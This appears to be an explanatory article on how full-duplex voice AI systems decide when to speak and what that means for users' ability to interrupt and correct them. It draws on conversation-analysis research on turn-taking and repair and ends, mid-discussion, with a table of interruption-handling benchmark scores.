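# Full-duplex conversational AI and human oversight: correcting, refusing, reflecting and monitoring when the AI does not wait for its turn

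## What is full-duplex AI, and how does it decide when to speak?

Full-duplex conversational AI is software that can listen to a person and speak at the same time. The term comes from telecommunications, where, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains, a full-duplex link transmits and receives at once. A telephone line is full-duplex, while a walkie-talkie is half-duplex because whoever holds down the button can't hear the other end. For most of their history, voice assistants worked more like walkie-talkies. These turn-based systems waited until the user seemed to have finished, then prepared a reply and played it. In July 2026, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's voice mode to a full-duplex model named GPT-Live. By then, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

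Moving to full duplex affects the user's control as well as their comfort. Turn boundaries are clumsy, but they give the user a period when the machine stays silent and a definite point at which it will act on what they have said. Without turn boundaries, both depend on how the model behaves.

### One request, three designs

Suppose someone chopping onions says to their phone, "Book a table for four on Friday at seven," then half a second later adds, "No, sorry, Saturday." A human listener would easily follow the correction. How a voice system handles it depends on how the system decides the request is over, and OpenAI's launch post compares three designs.

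The oldest design is a chain, or cascade, of three models. One transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such systems traditionally treated the user's turn as over once the sound level had crossed a threshold and then dropped to silence for about 300 milliseconds. The cook's pause in the kitchen lasts 500 milliseconds, so the chain transcribes a request for Friday and is still working on the reply when the cook says "Saturday." If the developers have added support for barge-in, where the user starts speaking while the system is speaking, the system can stop talking and take the correction as a second message. Otherwise, the cook may have to wait and repeat it.

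A longer threshold would let the cook finish this request but slow down every other one. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes this as the standing problem of OpenAI's earlier voice systems, where a turn detector that fires too soon cuts the user off and one that fires too late delays the reply. The transcript also omits tone and pacing, so if the cook's tone on "seven" suggested there was more to come, the language model never gets that clue.

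ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with one model that takes in audio and puts out audio. The model now receives the clue in the cook's voice, and the answer comes sooner. But a detector that measures silence still determines when the model starts working, and by then it has already ended the recording at "seven". Background noise can also trigger the detector wrongly. Thinking Machines, an AI company that builds full-duplex models, points out in *Interaction Models* that once a turn-based model starts generating its reply, it receives nothing new until it finishes or someone interrupts it.

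In a full-duplex design of the GPT-Live type, the model can respond without a separate component first declaring the turn over. It receives audio in small pieces, including the half-second of silence, and produces a piece of output for each one. While the cook talks, most of that output is silence. If the model stays silent through the gap, "No, sorry, Saturday" is the next part of the request. If it has already begun to say "Sure, Friday", the correction reaches it while it is talking, and its next piece of output can be silence or "Saturday, then", though nothing in the design guarantees this.

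The number of models in the chain and what controls the timing can vary separately. OpenAI's sequence of three generations combines the two, though it is a fair history of its own products. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which presents a French-language benchmark, counts some cascaded systems as full-duplex. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) classifies systems by timing alone, separating those with a dedicated turn-taking mechanism from those in which the model generates its words and their timing together. Lu and colleagues distinguish four levels at which the decision to speak can be made: a scheduler outside the language model, a small predictor that reads the language model's internal state, the sequence of tokens the model generates, or a representation that both voices share. They found no published system at the last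 level.

A developer who thinks an outside scheduler makes the AI speak too soon can raise the scheduler's threshold, for example from 300 milliseconds to 600. When timing is part of the model's token sequence, there is no threshold to change, and the closest alternatives are adding an instruction to the prompt or training the model further.

### Inside the loop

Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, is the usual reference point for token-level systems. It uses an audio codec, a program that compresses sound into a short series of numbers. According to Lu and colleagues, the codec produces 12.5 frames a second, so each frame covers 80 milliseconds. Each frame consists of eight tokens. The codec's designers trained the first token to carry what the speaker is saying, and the other seven add acoustic detail. Ten seconds of one voice makes 125 frames, or 1,000 tokens.

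The model keeps three streams side by side: the user's audio, its own audio, and a text stream with the words of its own speech. Kyutai calls the text stream an "Inner Monologue". It supplies the sense of what the voice will say, and the audio tokens supply the sound. Roy, Raiman and colleagues, in *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*, lay out the same arrangement for a model that they built on Moshi. One pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

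1. The codec turns the latest 80 milliseconds from the microphone into tokens on the user's stream.
2. A large network updates its state with everything so far, which includes both voices and the text.
3. It predicts the next item on the text stream, either a piece of a word or a filler symbol where no new word begins.
4. A smaller network predicts the eight audio tokens for the frame. They may encode speech or they may encode silence.
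5. The codec turns those tokens back into 80 milliseconds of sound. The output joins the history, and the loop starts again.

The model therefore has to generate silence as well as speech. To say nothing for ten seconds, it has to predict silence 125 times in a row, once for each 80-millisecond frame. A backchannel is a short "mhmm" or "yeah" with which a listener shows attention without trying to take over. The model produces one by predicting a few frames of voice among silent ones while the user is talking. An interruption starts the same way, and in its first frame it may be indistinguishable from a backchannel. It becomes an interruption if the model carries on and takes the floor, which is the recognised right to be the one speaking at that moment.

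Thinking Machines slices time more coarsely. Its model alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output, and the company calls each slice a micro-turn. Audio, video and text enter one interleaved sequence, and Thinking Machines stresses that silence and overlap remain part of the model's context. Goedecke points out in a blog post that a language model is either reading tokens or producing them at any instant, so it can't literally listen and talk at once. It switches between the two so quickly that a person can't tell.

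*D2* (2026), a paper on turning turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones, describes all these systems with one notation. It writes a spoken dialogue as a series of pairs, (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on, where each X is a stretch of the user's audio and each Y is the model's output for that stretch. The model uses all the earlier pairs as context for the next one. In a turn-based model, X is a complete user turn. In a full-duplex model, X is a short chunk, as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds in the *D2* system, and Y may be speech or nothing. A ten-second request is therefore one pair for a turn-based model and a hundred pairs for a full-duplex model with 100-millisecond chunks. The turn-based model also doesn't have to learn when to speak, because something else chooses the moment for it.

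"Decide" slightly overstates what a full-duplex model does. At each step it assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and the software draws one. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) points out that in models like Moshi, every draw determines whether to speak, what to say and whether to pause, but ordinary sampling does nothing to keep one draw consistent with the next. A single misplaced token, such as a word generated when the model should be listening, produces a sequence unlike anything in the training data, and the model has to continue from there.

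Even a small chance of error in each frame adds up over a pause. Suppose a model running at Moshi's rate has a one in a hundred chance, in each frame, of starting to talk when it should wait. A two-second pause contains 25 frames, so the chance of staying silent throughout is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78 per cent. The model would interrupt more than one such pause in five. With a one in a thousand chance per frame, it would interrupt about one in forty. Real predictions aren't independent, because each takes account of what came before. Still, to leave people room to think, the model has to predict silence correctly in every frame of a pause, while a turn detector with a long threshold only has to wait until the silence reaches that threshold.

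The loop also lets the model do things that a silence detector rules out. A user can ask the Thinking Machines model to interrupt whenever they say something wrong, translate while they are still talking, or count push-ups through the camera. The company notes that a turn-based system might answer "Sure thing!" to the push-up request and then keep waiting for a sound instead of counting.

A full-duplex model may also be able to use a tool. OpenAI says GPT-Live chooses its next move "many times per second", and that calling a tool is one of the options, alongside talking, staying quiet and cutting in. It doesn't give a frame length. NVIDIA's *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* describes a separate output channel on which VoiceChat predicts the script for a tool call. In the cook's case, a search for free tables could begin during the half-second gap, before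 "Saturday" arrives.

### One model talks while another works

A model that must produce output every 80 or 200 milliseconds can't pause for ten seconds to reason, and it can't be very large either. The Thinking Machines model has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time, and the company's larger models are for now too slow to run in real time. Developers commonly get around these limits by having the live voice model delegate harder tasks to another model, which works in the background while the live model keeps talking.

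In the kitchen example, the voice model might say that it is checking Saturday and ask whether the party would mind sitting outside. Meanwhile, the background model searches, compares restaurants and perhaps fills in a form. At launch, GPT-Live passed such work to GPT-5.5. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI opens a session with the background model and loads the initial context as soon as the voice conversation begins, so the first request doesn't have to wait for this setup. Audio travels on a separate path, so the voice doesn't stall when a slow tool delays a result.

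The designs differ in what the two models send each other. The Thinking Machines voice model sends the other model the whole conversation rather than a single query. The results stream back, and the voice model brings them into the conversation at a moment that suits what the user is doing. NVIDIA's scheme is the simplest: a developer writes a fixed "on-hold" message for each tool, and the voice model speaks it as the call goes out. OpenAI's example code for pairing GPT-Live with Codex, its programming agent, instructs Codex to answer in two short spoken sentences, which go back to the voice model. The user of such a system hears a brief spoken version of work that another model did silently.

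The background model adds a lot to the system's ability. In Thinking Machines' own results on BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning over spoken questions, its voice model scored 75.7 per cent alone and 96.5 per cent with the background model switched on. The person at the counter hears one voice and has no obvious way to tell which model an answer came from. Silencing the voice does not necessarily stop the task, because the two run on separate paths.

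### From Google Duplex to the end of 2026

The public first met the idea in 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Google Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make appointments. Despite its name, Duplex was a cascade, with its timing tuned to sound spontaneous. Lu and colleagues trace a line from it to systems that Ant Group used for outgoing calls in 2021 and Alibaba used for customer service in 2022. By then, both companies had trained classifiers to predict the end of a turn instead of relying on silence alone, and Alibaba's made its predictions from partial sentences.

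OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024 led people to expect that they could interrupt a voice assistant mid-sentence, though the first imitators remained half-duplex. Moshi followed later that year. In 2026, PersonaPlex kept Moshi's design but let developers choose the voice and role, which were fixed in Moshi. NVIDIA (2026) dates another of its models, Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, to 16 March. On 11 May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the Thinking Machines preview.

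GPT-Live came out on 8 July. OpenAI sees the launch as a step towards a future in which voice is the main way people interact with AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). Two weeks later the technology reached the desktop app, where users could have it carry out tasks on their computers hands-free, according to Forlini's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs Voicechat* (2026) gives release dates of 21 and 31 July for the company's newer VoiceChat, which NVIDIA calls the first open full-duplex model able to use tools. On 10 September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers at five cents a minute for the voice layer, which they could pair with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

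Releases continued through the autumn. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for GPT-Live-1.1 between entries for two October updates, which suggests that the model appeared that month. On 30 November Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live as a preview for developers. According to 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), the model places the user's speech and its own speaking state on one timeline, and it lets the user add conditions to a background task, change it or cancel it while it runs. This would let a cook who remembers a fifth guest halfway through the search update the request.

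Research in the same months also aimed to make such models easier to build. Earlier systems needed enormous amounts of speech. SyncLLM, from 2024, for example, was trained on 212,000 hours of synthetic dialogue. *An LLM Is All You Need* instead uses four training stages to build a full-duplex system around Qwen3-Omni, a general turn-based model that stays frozen. *D2* also starts from turn-based models. If conversions like these work well, any laboratory with a good turn-based model could build a full-duplex one fairly quickly.

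### What the channel allows and what the model does

A full-duplex model can receive the user's speech while it is talking, and can talk while the user is speaking. The term describes the channel, not how the model takes turns, so a full-duplex model doesn't necessarily interrupt more or listen better than a turn-based one. It could wait out every pause and never overlap with the user, while a turn-based system that replies after 300 milliseconds of silence will talk over anyone who stops to find a word.

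The best-known figure on the subject comes from Speak, a language-learning company. In early tests, it found that GPT-Live-1, which is free to interrupt, interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less than earlier turn-based systems, which were supposed to wait. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI published its customer's figure in a sales announcement without a sample size or method. A reduction is still plausible, since people speaking a foreign language pause a lot and silence detectors handle pauses badly.

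Speed doesn't clearly separate the two designs either. In a comparison published by Thinking Machines, its own model began replying 0.40 seconds after the user finished. Among rival commercial systems, which rely on turn detection, the fastest took 0.57 seconds and the slowest 2.14. The 0.17-second gap between the best of each design is small compared with the spread among the rivals. The difference was larger on a test with user interruptions, backchannels, background speech and remarks addressed to someone else, where the Thinking Machines model averaged 77.8 and the best rival 54.3. These are a developer's figures for its own product, but the larger advantage does appear where it would be expected from the design, when two speakers are making sound at once.

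A full-duplex channel lets a model speak at any time, but its training data mostly determines when it does. PersonaPlex was trained on 7,303 real telephone conversations, about 1,217 hours, and about 145,000 synthetic ones that trained it to act as an assistant or a customer-service agent. Roy and colleagues found that the model's speech patterns came from the real calls and its ability to follow instructions came from the synthetic ones. This suggests that its habits of pausing and murmuring agreement come largely from strangers chatting on the phone, who weren't trying to complete a task such as a booking.

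Lu and colleagues give a voice system five possible states (idle, listen, speak, wait and dual). Many published designs can in principle work in full-duplex states, but in practice their behavior stays within the patterns covered by their training and testing. Lu and colleagues call this a "realization gap". Near-identical designs can handle quite different situations if their builders trained them on different recordings, so the label "full-duplex" tells a buyer little about whether a model will stop talking when somebody says "no".

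In results published by 凤凰网, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live continued its sentence in 96.9 per cent of cases where the user only murmured agreement, and began speaking in 99.2 per cent of cases where the user smoothly handed over the turn. Those are good scores on prepared tests, but at the first rate, a person who murmurs agreement thirty times in a long call would still interrupt the model about once.

Developers can also choose to keep explicit turns. GPT-Live-1 offers optional turn detection for this purpose. A bank could use a full-duplex model for the conversation and still require a clear turn boundary before transferring any money.

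### User oversight and the provider's monitoring

User oversight means the user's practical ability to notice, stop, correct, refuse or reconsider what the AI says or does. In the kitchen, the cook first has to notice that the voice said "Friday". The cook may then want to cut the voice off, change the day, turn down a restaurant that asks for a deposit, or give up on going out. The ability has to be practical because a user who heard about the booking only after it had gone through had no oversight of it, even if they could in theory have said "stop".

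Providers also monitor conversations for safety. GPT-Live has safeguards that act while the model is speaking. When they detect possibly unsafe output, they can steer the model to a safer answer, show a safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. In the GPT-Live system card, a document on the model's risks and tests, OpenAI says it also applies the monitoring, review and enforcement it uses for text models to GPT-Live. Some of these systems still need separate messages, so OpenAI's servers reconstruct them from the overlapping speech.

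This kind of monitoring applies the provider's rules, and booking a table for the wrong night doesn't break them. Only the cook knows that Friday is wrong, and has known it for less than a second. A provider may also end a conversation that the user was content to continue. Live monitoring and letting users interrupt are therefore separate abilities, and a product can be excellent at either one while lacking the other.

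Thinking Machines argues that full-duplex models should help with oversight because users can rarely specify a task completely in advance, so good results depend on their clarifying and objecting along the way. It says current interfaces leave no room for this and so push users out of the work. This is a strong argument for letting users interject, since a correction that reaches the model mid-sentence can save a great deal that a later one can't. But the same design also lets the model interject, including during the half-second in which the cook remembered Saturday.

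## How do people use turns to interrupt, correct and refuse each other?

A restaurant worker taking the cook's booking by phone would also have to decide whether to speak in the half-second after "seven". The request is already complete, so the worker could reasonably start to answer, but waiting slightly longer would let them hear the correction, "No, sorry, Saturday." People make choices like this many times in any conversation, mostly without noticing. Conversation analysis, a field of sociology that works from recordings of everyday talk, has studied them since the 1960s.

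In 1974, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson published the best-known account of turn-taking, *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, which uses tape recordings to explain several features of conversation. Usually one person talks at a time. Two people often talk at once, but only briefly, and most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap or overlap. Nobody decides beforehand who will speak next, for how long or about what, whereas the rules of a debate fix the order and length of speeches. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Drafting A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, follows the text through four drafts in the Sacks archive and counts it among the field's defining papers.

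### Where the next speaker may start

Speakers build a turn out of units, which in English can be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. From the way a unit begins, listeners can predict roughly what it will take to finish it. The point at which it could be complete is a transition-relevance place, where another person may properly start. Here is the cook's request with a vertical bar at each such place that the grammar allows, and with the silence in seconds:

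> Book a table | for four | on Friday | at seven | (0.5) No, sorry, Saturday |

Listeners use intonation as well as grammar. If the cook's voice stays level on "table", they can hear that more is coming, so the first bar no longer applies. Sacks and colleagues did not explain exactly how people make these predictions, and hoped linguists would work it out.

At each transition-relevance place, three rules apply in order:

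1. If the speaker has chosen someone to go next, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak.
2. If the speaker has chosen nobody, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, but doesn't have to.

If the speaker does go on, the same three rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place.

In one of the recordings, Sara chooses Ben as the next speaker by asking, "Ben you want some", and he accepts. After a pause, she speaks again of her own accord, as the second rule allows, and asks Bill the same thing. Bill says "No." Her question obliges him to respond, and he can use that turn to refuse. In another recording, Ava remarks that two people were "on the outs" and adds "yih know?" When nobody answers for 0.7 seconds, she continues, as the third rule allows, just as her friend Bee also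 starts to speak.

Ava and Bee's collision is a normal result of the turn-taking rules. A listener who wants to speak has to start at the transition-relevance place, because a moment later the speaker may have continued. The first person to start gets the turn, so listeners have a reason to start early, and people who predict the same ending can all start together. The rules also give a speaker an exclusive right to talk only until the first unit could be complete, so in a conversation between two people, the listener should not have to wait longer than one unit for a proper chance to object.

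The best-known test of the timing is a 2009 study by Tanya Stivers and colleagues, who measured how quickly people responded to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of ten languages, including English, Danish, Japanese and Tzeltal, a Mayan language. In every language, the most common gap was between zero and 200 milliseconds. The average was about 7 milliseconds in Japanese and 469 in Danish, with a mean across the languages of roughly 200. People who answer that fast can't be waiting for 300 milliseconds of silence, as the older voice systems did, so they must be predicting the end of the question. But yes-or-no questions are an easy case, since the next speaker already knows whose turn it is and can often answer in a word. The study doesn't show how fast people come in when nobody has asked them anything, such as when a listener wants to object to a statement.

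### Five chances to clear up a misunderstanding

People often object through repair, the practices they use to fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In their 1977 paper *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose the term "repair" over "correction" because much of what they found involved no mistake. For example, people search for a forgotten name or rephrase something that sounded fine. They also let some real errors pass. The researchers concluded that anything a person says can, in principle, be repaired.

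The chances to start a repair come in a fixed order. Suppose the cook asks a partner, "Can you book the table for eight?" The cook means eight o'clock, but the partner thinks the cook means eight people.

1. *Same turn.* The cook notices the ambiguity in time and says, "Can you book the table for eight, eight o'clock I mean, at Rosa's?"
2. *Transition space.* The cook finishes the question, realises how it sounded and adds, "Eight o'clock."
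3. *Next turn.* The partner isn't sure and asks, "Eight people?" The cook answers, "No, eight o'clock."
4. *Third position.* The partner feels quite sure and replies, "Will they have a table that big?" The cook now sees the problem and says, "No, I don't mean eight people, I mean eight o'clock."
5. *Fourth position.* The partner replies, "If they've got room," which fits either meaning. The cook goes on, "It's just the four of us." This time the partner sees the problem: "Oh, you mean eight o'clock."

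Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, describes the last two positions in detail. Both depend on people showing how they have understood something by the way they respond to it. The cook learns what went wrong from the partner's question about a big table, even though the partner isn't trying to check anything. Schegloff calls these positions "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity", or shared understanding. If the couple miss all five chances, conversation has no regular place left for catching the problem. It will come up when the booking next matters, perhaps at the door of the restaurant, though some misunderstandings never come up again.

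His clearest case of third-position repair comes from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em," he says, and starts pointing. "I 'on't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," she tells him. He says "Oh!", pauses for eight seconds and begins again with the names of roads. Her correction cancels the answer he has already given and lets him give another. *Third turn repair* finds that this is the most common kind of repair that people start after the next turn.

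Fourth-position repair is rarer, and Schegloff warns that he had only a handful of cases. In one, Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk, thinking he only needs to look up a date. When he asks for one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one."

The order of the positions gives the person who caused the trouble the first two chances to fix it, and listeners mostly respect this. In a recording of children playing water tag, Steven counts "six", pauses, and goes on "eleven eight nine ten". Susan could correct him as soon as he says "eleven", but she waits until he reaches ten. Even then she only repeats what he said as a question, and after a second prompt from another child, Steven supplies the "seven" himself. Schegloff and colleagues found the same pattern throughout their recordings. Listeners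 wait until the turn is over, often for a moment longer, and when they speak up, they usually point to the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it. The paper calls this a preference for self-correction, where "preference" describes how conversation is organised, not what people privately want.

Listeners can indicate more or less precisely which part of what someone said caused a problem. "Huh?" indicates only that there was a problem. "Who?" narrows it to a person, a partial repeat such as "One ten?" identifies the words, and "You mean homosexual?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or reject. People tend to use the more precise forms, and will break off a vague one to replace it with a more precise one.

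Mark Dingemanse and colleagues counted such prompts in a 2015 study of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families. In about 48 hours of recordings, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, or roughly one every 1.4 minutes. The count leaves out repairs that speakers start themselves, which are much more common. All 12 languages had the same three basic types of prompt, and on average the prompt and the fix together took no longer than the remark they dealt with. So even people who share a language, and often know each other well, frequently check what the other meant, and they do it quickly. A voice assistant that made these checks slow or awkward would take away something people rely on constantly, although these figures don't show how often people would want to check what a machine had said.

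### What people do with the chances

People don't always take the chance to correct a misunderstanding. Schegloff describes a phone call between two sisters. Ann mentions that her husband Bud is out riding a bike, and Betty infers that he didn't go golfing. Ann thinks Betty is asking about her, and complains that she won't be able to go out in a boat for a long time. Betty could say, "No, I mean Bud." Instead she sympathises ("Awww") and a moment later asks about Bud's golf as if for the first time. This tactful approach works, but if Betty had dropped the subject, Ann would have had every reason to think she had understood the question.

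That possibility bears on an objection that Talbot Taylor and Deborah Cameron made to conversation analysis in 1987. Analysts justify their reading of a turn by pointing to how the next speaker took it. Taylor and Cameron argued that analysts must then justify their reading of that second turn by a third, and so on without end. Schegloff answers that analysts can stop where the participants do. Each response gives the original speaker an opportunity to say "no, I mean". If the speaker lets it pass, the two of them carry on as if they agree, and the analyst is entitled to do the same. He admits that the test isn't foolproof. His answer seems good enough for the practice of analysis, but the test establishes only that people have treated something as understood, and Betty's "Awww" would pass it.

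Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes a rare case in which the trouble remained after all the usual positions for repair had passed. One of the speakers eventually dealt with it by giving an explanation after the exchange was over, so fourth position isn't quite the last chance. But unlike an ordinary repair, the late explanation didn't prepare the way for a new response, which matters considerably for someone who has just agreed to the wrong thing.

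### What a listener gives up by saying "uh huh"

Stories, directions and explanations take more than one unit, and the listener could start talking at the end of each. Speakers can ask to keep talking by beginning with "first of all", by saying that something funny happened, or by rushing through the end of one sentence and taking a breath in the middle of the next. This works only if the listener goes along with it, often by saying "uh huh".

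In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), Schegloff calls sounds such as "uh huh" continuers, which are among the signals that engineers call backchannels. A listener who says "uh huh" shows that they take the speaker to be partway through something longer, and passes up the chance to say more. The listener also passes up the chance to begin a repair, which any remark may need and which would begin just after it. *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments* (1986) restates the point and separates continuers from reactions such as "Oh wow", which do something further.

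This explains why speakers hear "uh huh" as a sign that they are making sense. The listener could have said "what?" and didn't. But "uh huh" is weak evidence of understanding, because a listener who has misunderstood or stopped listening can say it just as easily. On a radio phone-in that Schegloff studied, a caller tells a long story about a judge who was sick of contracts with small print, and ends by saying that the judge declared the contract void. The host says "Mhhm" and waits for more, but the story is over, and the caller has to explain that it was meant to help a woman who had rung in earlier. The "Mhhm", which normally encourages a speaker to go on with a story, showed that the host had misjudged where this one ended.

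A listener can also use a continuer to hold back a reaction. Another caller dramatically acts out how she hailed a taxi, and the host answers "Mm hm" where he might have laughed. She then leaves the story to point out that she is waving her arm about in her own living room, and he laughs.

Position matters even more right after a question. After a statement, "mm hm" usually means "go on", but after a yes-or-no question it means "yes". For example, the cook might murmur along while their partner reads out a restaurant's terms, saying "mm hm" to "They've got a table at eight" and again to "They want a deposit". If the partner then asks, "Shall I pay it?" and hears another "mm hm", the partner has to work out whether the cook is still just listening or has agreed to spend the money. People can settle this quickly by asking, "Is that a yes?"

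In a comparison of conversations between college friends, Senko Maynard found in 1990 that Japanese speakers used these signals earlier and more often than Americans, frequently while the other person was in mid-sentence. The Americans mostly waited for points where the grammar was complete. This difference is not a good reason to conclude that the Japanese friends agreed with each other far more, because a murmur doesn't necessarily signal agreement.

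### When two people talk at once

People can hear while they speak, so human conversation has always been full-duplex. The pattern of one speaker at a time comes from how people behave, since air can carry several voices at once.

Much overlapping talk causes no trouble. In *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000), Schegloff set aside four kinds in which the speakers usually aren't competing. In the first, someone starts to reply just as the other person is finishing. In the second, a listener says "uh huh" while the other person is talking. In the third, a speaker who is stuck for a word accepts one from a listener, or lets the listener complete the sentence, which Gene Lerner has studied in detail. In the fourth, people do something together, such as congratulating a friend or laughing. Gail Jefferson showed that one person's laugh can invite others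 to join in.

Even when people do want the same turn, most overlaps end very quickly, usually because one person stops. Those who don't stop get louder, raise their pitch, change speed, break off and restart, or stretch a sound. Schegloff shows that in several cases the restarts and stretches are timed too well to be signs that people can't cope with talking and listening at once. In one case, Bee is telling Ava that she might go into the city while Ava talks over her. Bee speaks fluently until Ava reaches the word "anyway", which will finish Ava's sentence. Bee then stretches the first sound of "city" until Ava is done, and says the whole phrase again without overlap. To do this, she must have followed Ava's sentence closely enough to predict its end while producing her own.

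People can try repeatedly to make a point and still get no response. In a New York furniture shop, James and Vic are discussing a broken window that James found when he came back to the building he looks after. A third man, Mike, wants to say that whoever broke it could at least have let James know. He gives up partway through four attempts, and twice he finishes the sentence while somebody else is talking and nobody responds. Only his seventh attempt, most of which he says without competition, gets a reply ("Yeh dass ri:ght"). All three men could hear one another throughout, but Mike got no uptake, meaning a response that took account of what he had said, until the seventh try.

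Mike's difficulty also shows that these practices offer limited protection. When people talk over each other, somebody has to give way, but as Schegloff says, "organizationally speaking, it is a matter of indifference who withdraws", so a person with an urgent correction gets no priority over a person with a louder voice. People do share a strong expectation that talking over each other should end soon, and a speaker who cares about the other person can act on it by stopping.

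### Does everyone talk one at a time?

Early readers doubted the 1974 paper's claim that its rules held "in any conversation". Sacks and colleagues replied that only recordings could settle the matter. They reported that the model fitted Thai and New Guinea creole materials that other researchers had examined, and that linguists at a summer school in 1973 had found it consistent with the languages they knew. This was weak evidence for so broad a claim. The ten-language study by Stivers and colleagues provides much stronger evidence. It found that speakers in all ten languages tended to avoid both overlap and long gaps. It also helps to explain why visitors report such large differences, since a community whose replies come a quarter of a second later than they are used to may well seem slow or reserved, even though it follows the same pattern.

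Another objection is that some groups enjoy talking all at once. Deborah Tannen recorded a dinner with friends from different parts of the United States and found that the New Yorkers tended to overlap, while the Californians left more space. Schegloff doesn't deny that groups differ in how much they overlap, but he argues that people in all of them still aim for one speaker at a time. They show this during overlaps when they speed up, restart or drop out. He contrasts this with a crowd chanting at a match, where nobody tries to get a sentence out alone.

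This argument can be tested, even though it counts both orderly and disorderly talk as evidence for the rule. If a group had no such aim, its members should talk through long overlaps without any of those adjustments, and recordings could show that. The argument is weaker on a practical point, because even if New Yorkers and Californians follow the same basic rules, a Californian at that dinner table might have waited a long time for a pause in which to disagree.

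### Who gets to object

Turns give people frequent, predictable places to object, and a second chance when a reply reveals a misunderstanding. They don't guarantee that people will object, because the rules determine only who may speak, and the second rule gives the turn to whoever starts first. People who are junior, deferential or slow to find their words have the same openings under the rules but use fewer of them.

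Researchers disagree about why some people interrupt more than others. Don Zimmerman and Candace West found that men did most of the interrupting in mixed pairs, while in same-sex pairs the two speakers interrupted about equally. Geoffrey Beattie's work suggested that status mattered more than gender, and a study of couples found that the more dominant partner interrupted more, regardless of sex. Researchers disagree partly because it is hard to decide what counts as an interruption. A listener who comes in two words early may be eager, helpful or rude, and Schegloff avoids the word "interruption" in his analysis of overlap for this reason.

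Some societies assign turns openly by rank. Sacks and colleagues quote the anthropologist Ethel Albert, who worked in Burundi and described gatherings where the most senior person spoke first and the rest followed in order. In public, servants, women and others of low standing were supposed to keep silent until someone addressed them. Albert reported that juniors still got their views across. The second speaker would begin by agreeing with the first, saying that the first speaker was older and knew best. The second speaker could then argue the exact opposite without giving offence, so a listener who acted on the opening words would have mistaken a refusal for consent.

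## Can a user stop or correct the AI while it is speaking?

Full-duplex AI could give users more control because a correction such as the cook's "No, Saturday" can reach the model while it is still talking, perhaps in time to change the sentence. Thinking Machines compares turn-based conversation to settling a serious disagreement by email. It cites Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who studied how people reach a shared understanding, to argue that communication improves when people get each other's words immediately and can send and receive at the same time. The company also quotes the developer of another leading model, who reported that some people found the model too slow to work alongside and that it did better when left to run by itself. If slowness drives people away, a faster exchange would give them a reason to stay and keep correcting the model.

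An early correction is of little use unless the AI stops talking soon after the user speaks and then changes what it says. In tests from 2025 and 2026, systems were much better at stopping than at changing what they said.

### How long the voice keeps going

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on eight things that anyone in a conversation has to do. Just over half of its 4,691 test cases, published in October, come from recordings of real chats, meetings, customer-service calls and interviews. GPT-5.4 wrote the rest, and synthetic voices read them out.

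They scored each case in two steps. Immediate success means the model did the right thing at the right moment. Only then did they check follow-through, which means the model's later behaviour was consistent with that action. For example, a model that falls silent when the user cuts in scores an immediate success but fails on follow-through if it starts talking again while the user is still mid-sentence.

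Four of the eight actions need a live exchange, because the user's part depends on what the model is saying. For these, another language model followed the answer as it came out and chose when to play a recorded remark. Ten of the 14 models could take part, six of them open and four commercial (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, GPT-Realtime-2.1, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime). The table gives each group's lowest and highest scores as percentages.

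| Action | What the model should do | Open models: immediate | Open models: follow-through | Commercial models: immediate | Commercial models: follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Fall silent when the user cuts in | 95–99 | 71–100 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Recover | Speak again after an interruption and take account of it | 4–61 | 7–67 | 78–97 | 79–90 |
| Hold floor | Keep talking through sounds that don't call for a stop | 47–92 | 26–65 | 57–73 | 39–57 |
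| Ignore | While listening, disregard speech meant for someone else | 12–99 | 2–98 | 69–99 | 74–81 |
| Wait | Stay silent while the user talks or pauses | 9–98 | 18–74 | 89–100 | 74–96 |
| Take turn | Start a reply in time | 8–65 | 4–48 | 28–41 | 79–83 |
| Backchannel | Murmur suitably while the user talks | 0–31 | 0–70 | 0–4 | 33–100 |
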